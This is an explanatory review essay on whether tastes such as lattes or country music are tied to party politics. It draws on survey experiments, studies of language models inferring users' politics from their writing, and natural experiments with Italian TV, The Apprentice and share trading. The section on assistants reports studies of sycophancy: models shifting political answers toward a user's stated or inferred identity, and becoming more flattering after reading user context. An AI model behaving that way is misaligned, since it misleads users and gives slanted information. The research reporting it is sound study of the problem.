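### Is the pairing of taste and party arbitrary?

Under the copying model, conservatives might end up as the latte drinkers if history ran again, whereas under the values explanation they should avoid lattes every time.

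Macy and colleagues tested this with ten separate copies of an online survey, which they called worlds. They randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to the worlds and asked them to agree or disagree with 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. Participants in the other two worlds saw nothing about earlier answers.

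In the two worlds where participants could not see which party favoured a statement, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any statement. The average gap between the parties rose from about 8–11 percentage points in those worlds to 21–29 when participants could see this information. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable side in some worlds and Republicans in others. A statement about genetic information, for instance, drew more support from Democrats in two worlds and from Republicans in two others.

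Much depended on who answered first. In the worlds with influence, the party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The correlation was weaker in the worlds without influence, though the paper gives it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.18 is roughly the square of 0.43, the lower figure is probably a squared correlation, and the fairer comparison is between 0.67 and 0.43. Early answers still mattered more in the worlds with influence, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

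The team's second experiment, with 2,310 people, reversed that order. Participants first chose an explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. The researchers expected this change to strengthen social influence, but social influence weakened. In the worlds with influence, 38% of predictions went against the earlier answers. The correlation with the first ten people's answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without influence was 0.69. So when people first considered why a party might like an idea, the idea's own appeal affected their predictions more.

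Time may also reduce the role of chance. An earlier experiment, Music Lab, used the same method with unfamiliar songs, and some hits in one world were among the least popular songs in another. But a later analysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that results in the worlds with social influence were drifting towards the results without it. Macy and colleagues saw no such drift, though they could not rule it out over a longer period. They showed participants only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a few people who went against their party could not gradually erode a lead.

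The experiment probably overstates how arbitrary the real links between taste and party are. The team chose statements on which people had little existing opinion and asked for answers "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Many real links have identifiable causes, such as the dispute over Chick-fil-A's owner or the make-up of a singer's fan base. Chance seems more likely to decide which party adopts something new, when neither is yet associated with it.

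Someone who reached the first few users of a new hobby or gadget might therefore influence which party adopts it. But the researchers took participants' party loyalty as given. They found that influence changed which opinions Democrats held, but did not test whether it changed anyone's party loyalty.

### Do friends change each other's politics?

A taste can change people's politics through their friends only if it brings them new friends and those friends influence them. Most friendships are a poor test of that influence because people choose their friends. Colleges come closer to an experiment when they assign first-year roommates at random. One study of such roommates found that they have "a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology" (Strother and colleagues, 2021).

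So the company people keep can change their politics, at least a little. But roommates see far more of each other than people who meet at a weekly dance class. They also don't choose each other, whereas members of a class can avoid anyone whose politics they dislike.

Studies of friends who chose each other suggest that influence is weak. *Neither influence nor selection* found that American students tended neither to choose like-minded friends nor to become more like the friends they had. Mepham's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich followed cohorts of Swiss students over time, measured these two tendencies separately, and found that both generally had weak effects on polarization. These results are a problem for the copying model, which needs both tendencies, though very small effects could still build up over decades.

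Couples might influence each other more, and they do tend to share political views. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes this mostly to people choosing similar partners, but its own data leave more room for influence. If people had learned their politics at home and chosen partners who shared them, the two sets of parents, who are the grandparents in this study, should also have similar politics. The study found few significant links between the maternal and paternal grandparents' politics, so some couples may have become more alike after they met.

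The other half of the route, from a taste to new friends, is also weak for most tastes. In the earlier example, 55 of 100 Republicans and 45 of 100 Democrats like camping. If someone took up camping and made ten new friends at random among the campers, 5.5 of them would be Republicans on average, compared with 5 if she made friends at random in the whole group. The effect is larger for country music. By YouGov's figures, if the parties were equal in size, about 7 of 10 people who name it as their favourite genre would be Republicans. Ten new friends from among these fans would still include only about two more Republicans than ten from the whole group, and each friend probably has less influence than a roommate.

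The calculation assumes that a hobby's followers mix freely. But a local club may be far more one-sided than the hobby as a whole, and a newcomer could make friends from only one party. The same could be true of an online group, including one that a recommender system assembled from people with similar tastes.

### When politics comes first

People sometimes change even their identities, and not just their musical tastes, to fit their politics. In *Identity as Dependent Variable* (2020), the political scientist Patrick Egan used surveys that interviewed the same Americans repeatedly over four years. Small but significant shares of them changed how they described their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or class. Their earlier party and ideology predicted the direction of these changes, which tended to make them more like the typical member of their political side.

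Michele Margolis makes a similar case about churchgoing in *From Politics to the Pews* (2018). Many Americans drift away from religion in early adulthood, at about the age when their party loyalties take shape. When they later marry and have children, they decide whether to go back. Margolis followed members of the high-school class of 1965 and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to return to church. Their party loyalties came before their return, but someone who saw only surveys of older adults, in which churchgoers vote Republican, could easily assume that religion had come first.

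Neither study followed tastes in music or food. But changing a radio station takes much less effort than joining a church, so politics could plausibly shape everyday tastes too. If so, people who pick up a new taste from an app might lose it once the app stops promoting it, and return to what suits their political side.

This also complicates the usual test for confounding. Ruch and colleagues adjust for demographic traits because they treat them as existing before political views. That is reasonable for age and nearly always for race, but Egan's results suggest that political views also influence how people describe their religion or class in a survey. Controlling for such a trait can then remove part of the effect of politics on taste and wrongly attribute it to demographics.

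## What tastes reveal about a person's politics

A person's tastes can help predict their politics whether the politics or the tastes came first. But most single tastes correlate only weakly with party, so a good guess usually takes many of them.

### How weak cues add up

In an invented group of 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, 30 of the Republicans and 20 of the Democrats like fishing. Republicans therefore make up 30 of the 50 people who like fishing, or 60%. Learning that someone in the group likes fishing raises the chance that the person is a Republican from 50% to 60%.

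Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine several tastes. The odds that the stranger is a Republican start at 1 to 1. Fishing is 1.5 times as common among Republicans, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to 60%. Four other tastes with the same split would each multiply the odds by 1.5 again, raising the chance to 69%, 77%, 84% and finally about 88%, or odds of 7.6 to 1.

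Very few people would have all five tastes: about 24 in every 10,000 Republicans and 3 in every 10,000 Democrats. For everyone else, a program that guesses politics must also consider the tastes they lack, which are weaker evidence. Not fishing lowers the chance that someone is Republican only from 50% to 47%. The best rule is to guess "Republican" for anyone with at least two of the five tastes. It would be right about 60% of the time across the whole group, compared with 55% for a rule based on fishing alone. With 100 such tastes, the best rule would be right about 88% of the time. A company that holds years of someone's viewing history is therefore much better placed to guess their politics than a neighbour who knows only that they fish.

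The chance also depends on how common Republicans are where the stranger lives. In a district where 80% of people are Democrats, the same five tastes would raise the chance that the stranger is a Republican from 20% to only 65%.

All these figures are correct only if the tastes are independent within each party, so that Republicans who fish are no more likely than other Republicans to enjoy country music. In practice, tastes cluster. Someone who grew up in the countryside may have picked up both, so the music adds less evidence about party once the fishing has been counted. If 60% of the Republicans who fish like country music, as do 50% of the Democrats who fish, the music multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance rises to 64% instead of 69%. If the same people always had all five tastes, the last four would add nothing, and a program that wrongly treated them as independent would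 report 88% confidence in guesses that were right 60% of the time.

### From Facebook likes to language models

Researchers were making such guesses long before chatbots. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, trace this work to studies of Facebook likes, browsing histories, personal websites and music-listening records. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook likes could predict private traits. The Belgian study of likes described earlier applied the idea to party preference.

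These older methods generally had to be trained on records of many people whose traits the researchers already knew. A large language model has already learned many associations between culture and politics from its training text, so anyone can get a guess about a person's politics by typing a sentence or two. Political campaigns already use personal data to tailor messages to groups of voters, and guesses that take so little effort make this easier.

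Lee and colleagues tested how well two models from 2024 could do this with people's online writing. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B is a much smaller one from Meta that anyone can download. Newer models may do better.

The first set of texts came from Debate.org, a site where pairs of users argued over a proposition. The team used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who identified as Republicans or Democrats on their profiles. The site sorted debates into 23 categories, and the team counted every category except "Politics" as general.

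Reddit users don't state a party, so the team sampled 1,000 people from each of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, choosing only those whose comments there had been well received. It then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments from across Reddit, left out those in the two forums, and joined each person's comments in the same forum into one text. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 categories.

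The models labeled each text "Republican" or "Democratic" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team measured success with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the two parties were about equally represented, the score should be close to the share of correct guesses.

A single general text revealed little about a person's politics. But GPT-4o scored around 0.5 on the texts it was least sure about and above 0.8 on those it was most sure about. The team therefore tried taking a majority vote across only each person's highest-confidence texts. GPT-4o's scores were as follows.

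| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's highest-confidence general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| A person's highest-confidence political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o could guess the party of about four in five of these Reddit users without seeing anything they wrote in a forum classed as political. This is less like the fishing example than it first appears, because the method worked mainly by finding a few revealing texts rather than by adding up many faint hints. On average, the guesses relied on 2.4 of a person's 21 general texts, although each text may contain several hints.

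Picking the right texts also explains much of GPT-4o's advantage over older methods. In a separate comparison that scored a fifth of the data at a time, GPT-4o reached 0.689 on Reddit users' general texts, while the best older classifier reached 0.619. The older classifiers produced no confidence ratings, so they had to use a simple majority vote, and GPT-4o scored only 0.642 when it used the same method.

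### How non-political were the texts?

A text counted as general based on where it was posted, regardless of its content. On Debate.org, the words associated with high confidence included "abortion" in the Health category and "tax" in Economics. The general Reddit forums included r/climateskeptics, r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/MarchAgainstNazis, though most people would call a post in any of these political.

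Lee and colleagues addressed this by training a program to recognise political texts. They removed the texts it flagged from the general categories and repeated the test on users it had not been trained on. GPT-4o's score on Reddit fell to 0.722, losing about a quarter of its advantage over chance, while its score on Debate.org hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.745 and 0.657 after the same filtering.

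When the team tested how well the filter could tell political texts from general ones, it scored 0.80 on Debate.org but only 0.67 on Reddit. Some political text probably remained in the Reddit data, and removing it might have further lowered the score for predicting people's politics.

On Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred people's politics almost as well from their arguments about religion (0.742) as from their political ones (0.750), and fairly well from those about science (0.698) and health (0.687). It did worse with sport, music, fashion and film, so the tastes that a playlist or a shopping app could most easily change were among the least revealing. In general, a topic revealed more if its language resembled political language or if many of the people who debated it also debated politics.

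Some terms within these topics were exceptions. In the Reddit discussions of cars, "car" was a low-confidence term but "Tesla" was a high-confidence one, as was "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Tesla and Taylor Swift both have recent political associations, like the Facebook pages that divided people most.

The Reddit result would probably be weaker for a more typical group of voters. Someone whose comments are popular in a party's own forum is likely to be more partisan than the average voter, and may bring up politics or use a party's favourite phrases elsewhere. Praet and colleagues found that people who followed political news closely also had more one-sided tastes. The test left out independents and people with little interest in politics, whose views might be harder to infer and whose votes a manipulator might find easier to change. To check the labels, five of the researchers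 guessed the party behind 50 comments and were right 85% of the time on average. But those comments came from the two partisan forums, so the check shows that people there sound partisan, not how they vote.

Ordinary users' politics seem harder to infer. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in four countries. For 212 of the Indian donors, they also had search and YouTube histories and a survey answer about voting preference in the 2024 general election. A larger Llama model guessed this preference with an F1 score of 0.52 from ChatGPT messages, 0.46 from Google searches and 0.29 from the list of YouTube videos watched. Of the three sources, the video list is the closest to a record of tastes.

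These scores aren't directly comparable with those for Americans, because India has many parties and random guessing would probably not score 0.5. Still, voting preference was the hardest of six traits to guess from ChatGPT messages, even though the messages could have included political opinions. The researchers filtered out only statements about traits such as age, gender and religion.

In the same study's full group of 1,057 people, the model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. A program that relies on stereotypes about taste and party would similarly mistake liberals who fish for conservatives.

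### What assistants do with a guess

An assistant that guesses a user's politics may not act on the guess, but there is good evidence that many models change their answers when someone states a political identity. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the questions came without an introduction, 70% to 77% of answers, depending on the model, were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Researchers call this tendency to fit answers to the user's views sycophancy.

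A political label can have this effect even if the user expresses no opinion on the subject. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items for a user described as one of nine political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Other language models then scored the comments from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). All 13 models shifted towards the views expected of such a user, some by as much as 9 points.

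These tailored answers could also be hard to spot. The judges flagged 18% of the ordinary comments for treating one side as the only defensible one, compared with 30% when the model was given the user's political type and 38% when the user had instead argued for a position. However, the labels were political and came with a description of the group, so the models didn't need to infer anyone's politics from their tastes.

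Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, four statements about a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They saved these either as custom instructions, which a user writes, or in ChatGPT's memory, which it compiles from conversations. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended clean energy to the user with liberal views in the custom instructions, and advised the one with conservative views to "finish physical border barriers where needed". Its answers about news stories and scientific developments showed no clear political pattern.

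The study was small, and the researchers compared the answers mostly by reading them. They also measured the overlap in distinct words between pairs of answers. The average overlap was 0.24 between the conservative and liberal users with custom instructions, and 0.23 between the conservative user's answers with custom instructions and with memory. By this measure, changing the user's politics affected the answers no more than switching from custom instructions to memory did. The four statements are all explicitly political, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT would react to a love of country music.

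The most direct test involving a taste comes from an older paper, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), which examined when GPT-3.5 refused requests. The researchers first had simulated users introduce themselves as conservatives or liberals. The model refused 44% of right-leaning requests from conservatives and 76% of the same requests from liberals. It refused 68% of left-leaning requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals.

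Next, the simulated users introduced themselves as fans of different American football teams. For each team, Li and colleagues compared the pattern of refusals with the patterns for declared conservatives and liberals. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more the model treated its simulated fans like conservatives. The correlation was 0.42, so political differences between fan bases accounted for about 18% of the variation between teams. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, so they may have contained other cues. In one, a Minnesota Vikings fan also mentions coming from the Midwest. A test with a current model and one-line introductions would be needed to tell whether the team alone has this effect.

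Real conversations contain a mixture of such cues. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, mainly for everyday tasks such as coursework, food and travel. Two models then read each student's conversations, guessed the student's politics and explained a possible government policy on ten subjects. Students judged the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

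The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely each explanation reflected their own views, without knowing whether the model had seen their conversations. On average, the model's access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had made no guess. This suggests that the models used what they had inferred about students' politics. However, some students may simply have rated both the guesses and the explanations generously, and the analysis did not fully rule this out.

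Jain and colleagues found a different pattern for personal advice. They gave models ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model failed to suggest that the person was at fault. Adding a short profile of the user, compiled from the user's conversations, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Where the researchers could test it, the increase did not depend on how well a model understood the user's personality. Some models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user. An assistant can therefore become more flattering over time without having worked out the user's politics.

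Few studies follow the whole chain from an everyday taste, through a guess about politics, to a different political answer. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised models, tested only traits that users had stated, and it names the effects of inferred traits as an important gap. Weak guesses reduce the average effect. If an assistant is right about 60% of its users and tailors its answers to all of them, the other 40% get answers meant for the opposite side, and the net push towards users' existing politics is a fifth of what perfect guesses would produce.

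Individual users could still notice a large difference. The woman who began listening to country music because of her car radio might start to get conservative-sounding answers about taxes. If those answers changed her mind, her taste in music would have played a part only because the assistant misread it as a sign of her politics and responded with political content.

### Why a good proxy may be useless for changing votes

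GPT-4o's score of 0.799 measures how well people's posts track their politics, but it doesn't show whether changing what they post about would change their politics.

If an app persuaded a loyal Republican to listen to Taylor Swift and post about her, a language model might start to classify him as a Democrat even if his politics had not changed. A test of whether new tastes change people's politics therefore cannot rely on politics inferred from those tastes.

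A preference that is a poor proxy for a person's politics might still change votes. For example, a television series could attract slightly more Democrats than Republicans and then make some of those Democrats more conservative. Its audience could end up evenly split between the parties, so knowing that someone watches it wouldn't help predict that person's politics.

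## Whether changing what people watch or do changes their politics

It is hard to tell whether a television series changes its viewers' politics, because their politics may influence what they choose to watch. Researchers can learn more when something unrelated to politics affects who watches. In Italy in the 1980s, mountains partly determined which towns could receive the television channels owned by Silvio Berlusconi, who later became prime minister.

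### Entertainment television in Italy

From 1976, Italian law let private television stations broadcast locally but not nationally. Some companies got around this by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time. Berlusconi launched such a network in 1980 and had bought two competitors by 1984. In 1985 his company, which later became Mediaset, reached about half the population with a good signal, mostly through transmitters it had taken over from local stations. By the end of 1990 it reached 98%.

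The channels had no newscasts until 1991. Between 1983 and 1987, light entertainment filled 63% of their airtime and films another 27%, while the state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes. Berlusconi announced his party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993, three months before the election that first made him prime minister.

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) examined whether towns that received Mediaset's channels early voted differently later. Mediaset had reached richer and larger places first, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers used engineering software to calculate the signal each town received in 1985 and the signal it would have received without hills in the way. For example, a ridge might block the signal to only one of two towns equally far from a transmitter.

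The researchers compared towns in the same small electoral district and local labour market, and adjusted for altitude and ruggedness. In this comparison, signal strength was not significantly linked to how towns had voted from 1976 to 1992. Towns with stronger signals still had slightly higher incomes and more schooling, so the researchers adjusted for those too. They could not rule out other unmeasured differences.

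A Mediaset signal stronger by one standard deviation (about 124 decibels) raised Forza Italia's share of the vote in 1994 by 0.85 percentage points. In Indonesian data that the researchers cite, a difference of about 100 decibels separates places where almost nobody can watch a channel from places where almost everyone can. So 0.85 points is roughly the gap between a town that could watch Mediaset in 1985 and one that could not. The estimate was almost the same (0.88) among towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, which Mediaset had little reason to target.

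This figure reflects only about three extra years of entertainment, because nearly all towns had the channels by 1990. Durante and colleagues estimate that, if every year had the same effect, all the entertainment of the 1980s added about 1.5 points to Forza Italia's share. Without it, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 single-member seats that the two main coalitions contested in 1994.

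The early towns continued to favour Forza Italia by 0.7 to 1.0 points in every election up to 2008. In 2013 this advantage nearly vanished, but the same towns gave about 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo. It was highly critical of Berlusconi, and Italians tended to see it as leaning left. Both parties had a populist style, presenting themselves as outsiders who sided with ordinary people against professional politicians. The Five Star result is less secure than the earlier ones because it is only about twice its standard error and is one of ten results the researchers report for that election.

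Survey answers also suggest that viewers became more populist rather than more conservative. For each standard deviation increase in signal strength, people were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, and 4 points more likely to agree that immigrants steal jobs. Their views on abortion, same-sex couples and common-law marriage did not differ significantly.

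### Why children and older viewers changed

In the same surveys, the effect on voting for Forza Italia was 7.8 percentage points among people who had been under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older. It was not significant at any age in between. Children and older people also watched the most television.

These two figures are probably too high. The two groups made up about 20% of voters, so if nobody else changed, an overall effect of 0.85 points would mean an average effect of only about 4 points among them. The overall effect in the surveys was larger, at nearly 3 points, but the surveys compared people across whole provinces, which are much bigger and more varied than the areas in the main analysis.

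Durante and colleagues attribute the children's votes to television's effect on their skills and interest in public life. In a 2012 test of Italian adults, those who had been under 10 in 1985 scored about 0.25 SD lower in numeracy and 0.2 SD lower in literacy for each SD of signal strength, though the literacy gap was not statistically significant at the usual level. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. A likely reason is that entertainment took time from reading, study and social activities.

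Forza Italia was more popular with less educated and less engaged voters. Its manifestos were easier to read than those of other parties, and Berlusconi used more common words on television than other leaders did. Grillo spoke the most like Berlusconi, which fits the later turn to Grillo's Five Star Movement.

The effect on skills looks smaller in military records. Among 1.36 million conscripts who had been 7 to 12 years old in 1985, each SD of signal lowered intelligence test scores by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, depending on how narrowly the researchers compared areas. The average score was 5.1 and 2.4% of the men scored 1 or 2, so the SD was at least about 0.5. The difference was therefore no more than about 0.1 SD, less than half of the numeracy gap in the adult test. Some of the conscripts had been older when the channels arrived, which might partly explain the smaller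 effect. The test scores and the votes also come from different people, so the evidence does not show that the children whose skills suffered were the ones who later voted for Berlusconi.

Older viewers probably changed their votes because of explicitly political content. They showed no decline in civic engagement, but entertainment had drawn them to Mediaset's channels, and they had become attached to them. When Mediaset introduced newscasts in 1991, people who had been 55 or older in 1985 were about 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset for each standard deviation increase in signal. Those newscasts strongly favoured Berlusconi.

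The evidence doesn't support gratitude or familiarity as a simpler explanation. More than 90% of Italians knew who Berlusconi was in 1994, and people in the early towns were no more likely to know who he was. They also didn't rate him significantly higher overall.

### *The Apprentice* and Donald Trump

Unlike Berlusconi, who owned the channels, Donald Trump was the star of a single show, *The Apprentice*, which began on the American network NBC in 2004. Contestants competed for a job running one of his companies, and the programme portrayed him as a brilliant businessman. A 2007 episode showed someone holding a "Trump for PRESIDENT" sign. At its peak the show had 28.1 million viewers.

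In a survey of 916 white voters shortly before the 2016 election, people who had watched every season of *The Apprentice* were 28 percentage points more likely to support Trump than people who had never watched it, after adjusting for ideology, demographics and general viewing habits. Kim and Patterson (2024), who analyse the survey in *The American Viewer*, say this does not prove the show had an effect. Only 40 people had watched every season, and some Trump supporters may have exaggerated how much they had watched.

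The researchers got better evidence from people's habit of leaving the television on after a programme ends. In the 2004–05 season, *The Apprentice* followed the sitcoms *Joey* and *Will & Grace* on Thursday evenings. A rating point is 1% of the potential audience, and for each extra point the sitcoms had in a county, *The Apprentice* had about 0.6 of a point more. The researchers assumed this extra audience came from habit rather than interest in Trump, and tested whether counties with more of it later voted for him.

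In the 2016 Republican primaries, each extra rating point of this kind raised Trump's vote share by 0.24 percentage points. His share would have been a little over 1 percentage point higher in a county with ratings one standard deviation (4.83 rating points) higher. That could matter in a close contest with many candidates. Kim and Patterson found no significant effect in the general election, where most people vote for their usual party.

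The main doubt is whether counties that watched more NBC sitcoms differed in some other way that later favoured Trump. The researchers adjusted for factors including past voting, race, income, education and religion. They also found that ratings from July 2005, when *Will & Grace* aired in the 9 p.m. slot instead of *The Apprentice*, did not predict more votes for Trump.

The paper's other checks may be less reassuring. The standard errors for the general election and the 2012 Republican primaries are about a hundred times smaller than those for the 2016 primaries, which suggests that the paper gives some vote shares as proportions and others as percentages. If so, the general-election estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect almost as large as the one in the primaries. The estimate for Mitt Romney in the 2012 primaries would be about 0.2 percentage points per rating point, nearly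 as large as Trump's in 2016, though it was not statistically significant. Romney did not host the show, so an effect of that size would suggest that the counties themselves differed.

Mueller and Schwarz (2022), in *From Apprentice to President?*, compared ratings for the 2015 season of *The Apprentice* with voting in nearly 3,000 counties and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Counties where the show was popular voted more Republican in 2016 and 2020, but the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the 2012 vote and for the ratings of other NBC shows broadcast at similar times, such as *The Voice*. In most versions of the analysis, each additional rating point was associated with a change of between −0.4 and 0.2 percentage points in the Republican share. The researchers also found no positive effect when they split the counties by age, race, education and many other characteristics.

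The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since neither found a significant effect in the general election. In the primaries, Mueller and Schwarz estimate that each additional rating point was associated with a 0.6-point fall in Trump's share, with a standard error of 1.4. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −3.3 to 2.1, which easily includes the 0.24 that Kim and Patterson found. The two studies also measured different audiences. The early seasons drew far more people, and viewers who came across Trump in 2004 had a decade to get used to him.

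Researchers disagree about what NBC ratings show. Kim and Patterson use the popularity of neighbouring programmes as a source of accidental viewing, while Mueller and Schwarz treat it as a sign of what a county is like and adjust for it. In Mueller and Schwarz's simpler models, counties where people watched more of the other NBC shows also moved towards the Republicans after 2012, even though those shows had nothing to do with Trump. This link faded once they adjusted for more county characteristics, and it did not appear in the primaries. Still, it is a reason for caution about any result that relies on NBC audiences being politically neutral.

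Ronald Reagan hosted *General Electric Theater* on CBS from 1954 to 1961. According to Kim and Patterson, Heyu Xiong used CBS signal strength to show that exposure to the programme helped Reagan in the 1976 Republican primaries and, to a lesser extent, in general elections. Television hosts may gain more in primaries because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, and so may rely more on a familiar and trusted face.

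If the effect of *The Apprentice* is real, it fits the messenger route, in which people come to trust someone through entertainment and later support that person politically. It doesn't show that a taste for reality television makes people Republican, since watching a similar show with a different host would presumably not have helped Trump.

### Trading shares

Experiments that assign an activity at random avoid most of these problems. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) had adults in England invest in financial assets for six weeks. Some conservatives in the United States had long hoped that owning shares would turn people into Republicans. However, it was unclear whether investing changed anyone's views or attracted people who already favoured free markets.

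Margalit and Shayo recruited about 2,700 people, most of whom had never invested in the stock market. According to an early draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017), a lottery assigned 520 of them to a control group and the rest to make weekly investment decisions. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce with £50 of real money. Others traded with pretend money, or traded assets whose value depended on the results of American baseball teams. The researchers asked about political attitudes in a separate survey with a different design, so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

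People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on questions about inequality, personal responsibility and the role of luck in success, by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. If Labour voters averaged 30 and Conservative voters 70 on a 100-point scale, the shift would be about 4 to 6 points. The effect was larger among left-wing voters. The researchers report in their summary for the economics website VoxEU that the overall effect of investing had largely persisted a year later.

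Participants' support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market also rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24% to 32%. But there was no effect on their views about spending on unemployment assistance. Investment returns made little difference, and participants' tolerance for risk didn't change enough to explain the result. Margalit and Shayo conclude that people became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

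The baseball group is especially relevant to lifestyle preferences. Its members used the same trading platform and could also win or lose money, but they learned about baseball results instead of companies. Their views moved less, and the change was not statistically significant. This suggests that the content of the activity mattered more than the excitement of trading, though less strongly than it may seem, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the true effects are the same.

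An earlier experiment, reported in *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018), measured votes as well as attitudes. About six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, the researchers randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100. Those with assets made weekly buying and selling decisions for up to seven weeks. The researchers gave them no political messages and asked about their votes in separate surveys.

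Left and right in Israel divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Among the investors, support for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, was 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the control group's 36%. Support for left-wing parties, which favoured negotiations, was 4 to 6 points higher than the control group's 25%. The change was still present in voting intentions a year later.

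Peace talks tend to raise share prices, so participants might have voted for the left just to make money on their assets. To test this, Jha and Shayo randomly chose some participants whose investments would end before election day. The effect was at least as strong in this group, which no longer had anything to gain from the result. Investors were also more likely to expect a peace agreement to help Israel's economy, which suggests that following the market led them to think more about the cost of the conflict. The researchers call their tests of the mechanism exploratory and warn that some groups may have been too small. They also recruited extra swing voters, so the effect might be smaller in a more typical group.

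The same activity therefore moved people to the right in England and towards left-wing parties in Israel. These results are compatible because the Israeli investors' views on economic policy shifted only slightly to the right, if at all, and different issues divided the parties in the two countries. Someone who wanted to change votes by encouraging people to invest would need to know which political questions investing would bring to mind, and these could vary by country.

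### Looking at a flag

The experiments with shares took weeks, but in 2011 the psychologists Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin reported that a single brief exposure to the American flag moved people towards the Republican Party for up to eight months. In one experiment, participants looked at photographs, some of which contained flags, and then answered questions about their political views. Psychologists call it priming when something a person has just seen influences a later judgement without the person noticing.

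In 2014 the Many Labs project, which retested 13 well-known psychological effects on more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, found almost no effect of the flag. Some of the original researchers later suggested that the flag's influence had faded over time. If so, it still could not be used to change votes today.

Even if the effect of seeing the flag had held up, it would be little evidence that lattes change people's politics, because a national flag has an obvious connection with politics and many Americans associate it with one party more than the other. If seeing a flag doesn't make people more Republican, seeing a coffee cup is unlikely to make them more liberal. But the experiments did not test whether a symbol might work more slowly, through how other people treat the person who displays it.

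### Tastes that have nothing to do with politics

Some activities and programmes have content that bears on political choices, even when nobody mentions a party or a policy. People who trade shares learn about companies, prices and economic risk, and *The Apprentice* gave viewers a favourable impression of a future candidate. Drinking lattes has no comparable content, and it is hard to think of a policy that it would lead people to support.

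Some lifestyle preferences, such as driving an electric car or drinking raw milk, fall between owning shares and drinking lattes because they can give people a stake in particular laws or subsidies. Shows within the same genre can also differ in their political effects. Kim and Patterson cite earlier work by Kim in which rags-to-riches reality shows strengthened viewers' belief in the American Dream and made them more tolerant of income inequality. A cookery contest in which poor contestants become rich might therefore shift views on the economy a little, while one that is only about cakes would not. Steering viewers from the second to the first would change what they learn about success without necessarily changing how much they like cookery shows.

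Italians who grew up with Mediaset are harder to fit into this account, because their votes changed even though the programmes had almost no news and the children gained no special loyalty to the channels' newscasts. If Durante and colleagues are right, their votes changed because television replaced reading and social life, which requires a lot of viewing at an early age. Persuading an adult to watch quiz shows instead of films, or to listen to country music instead of jazz, wouldn't replace anything comparable.

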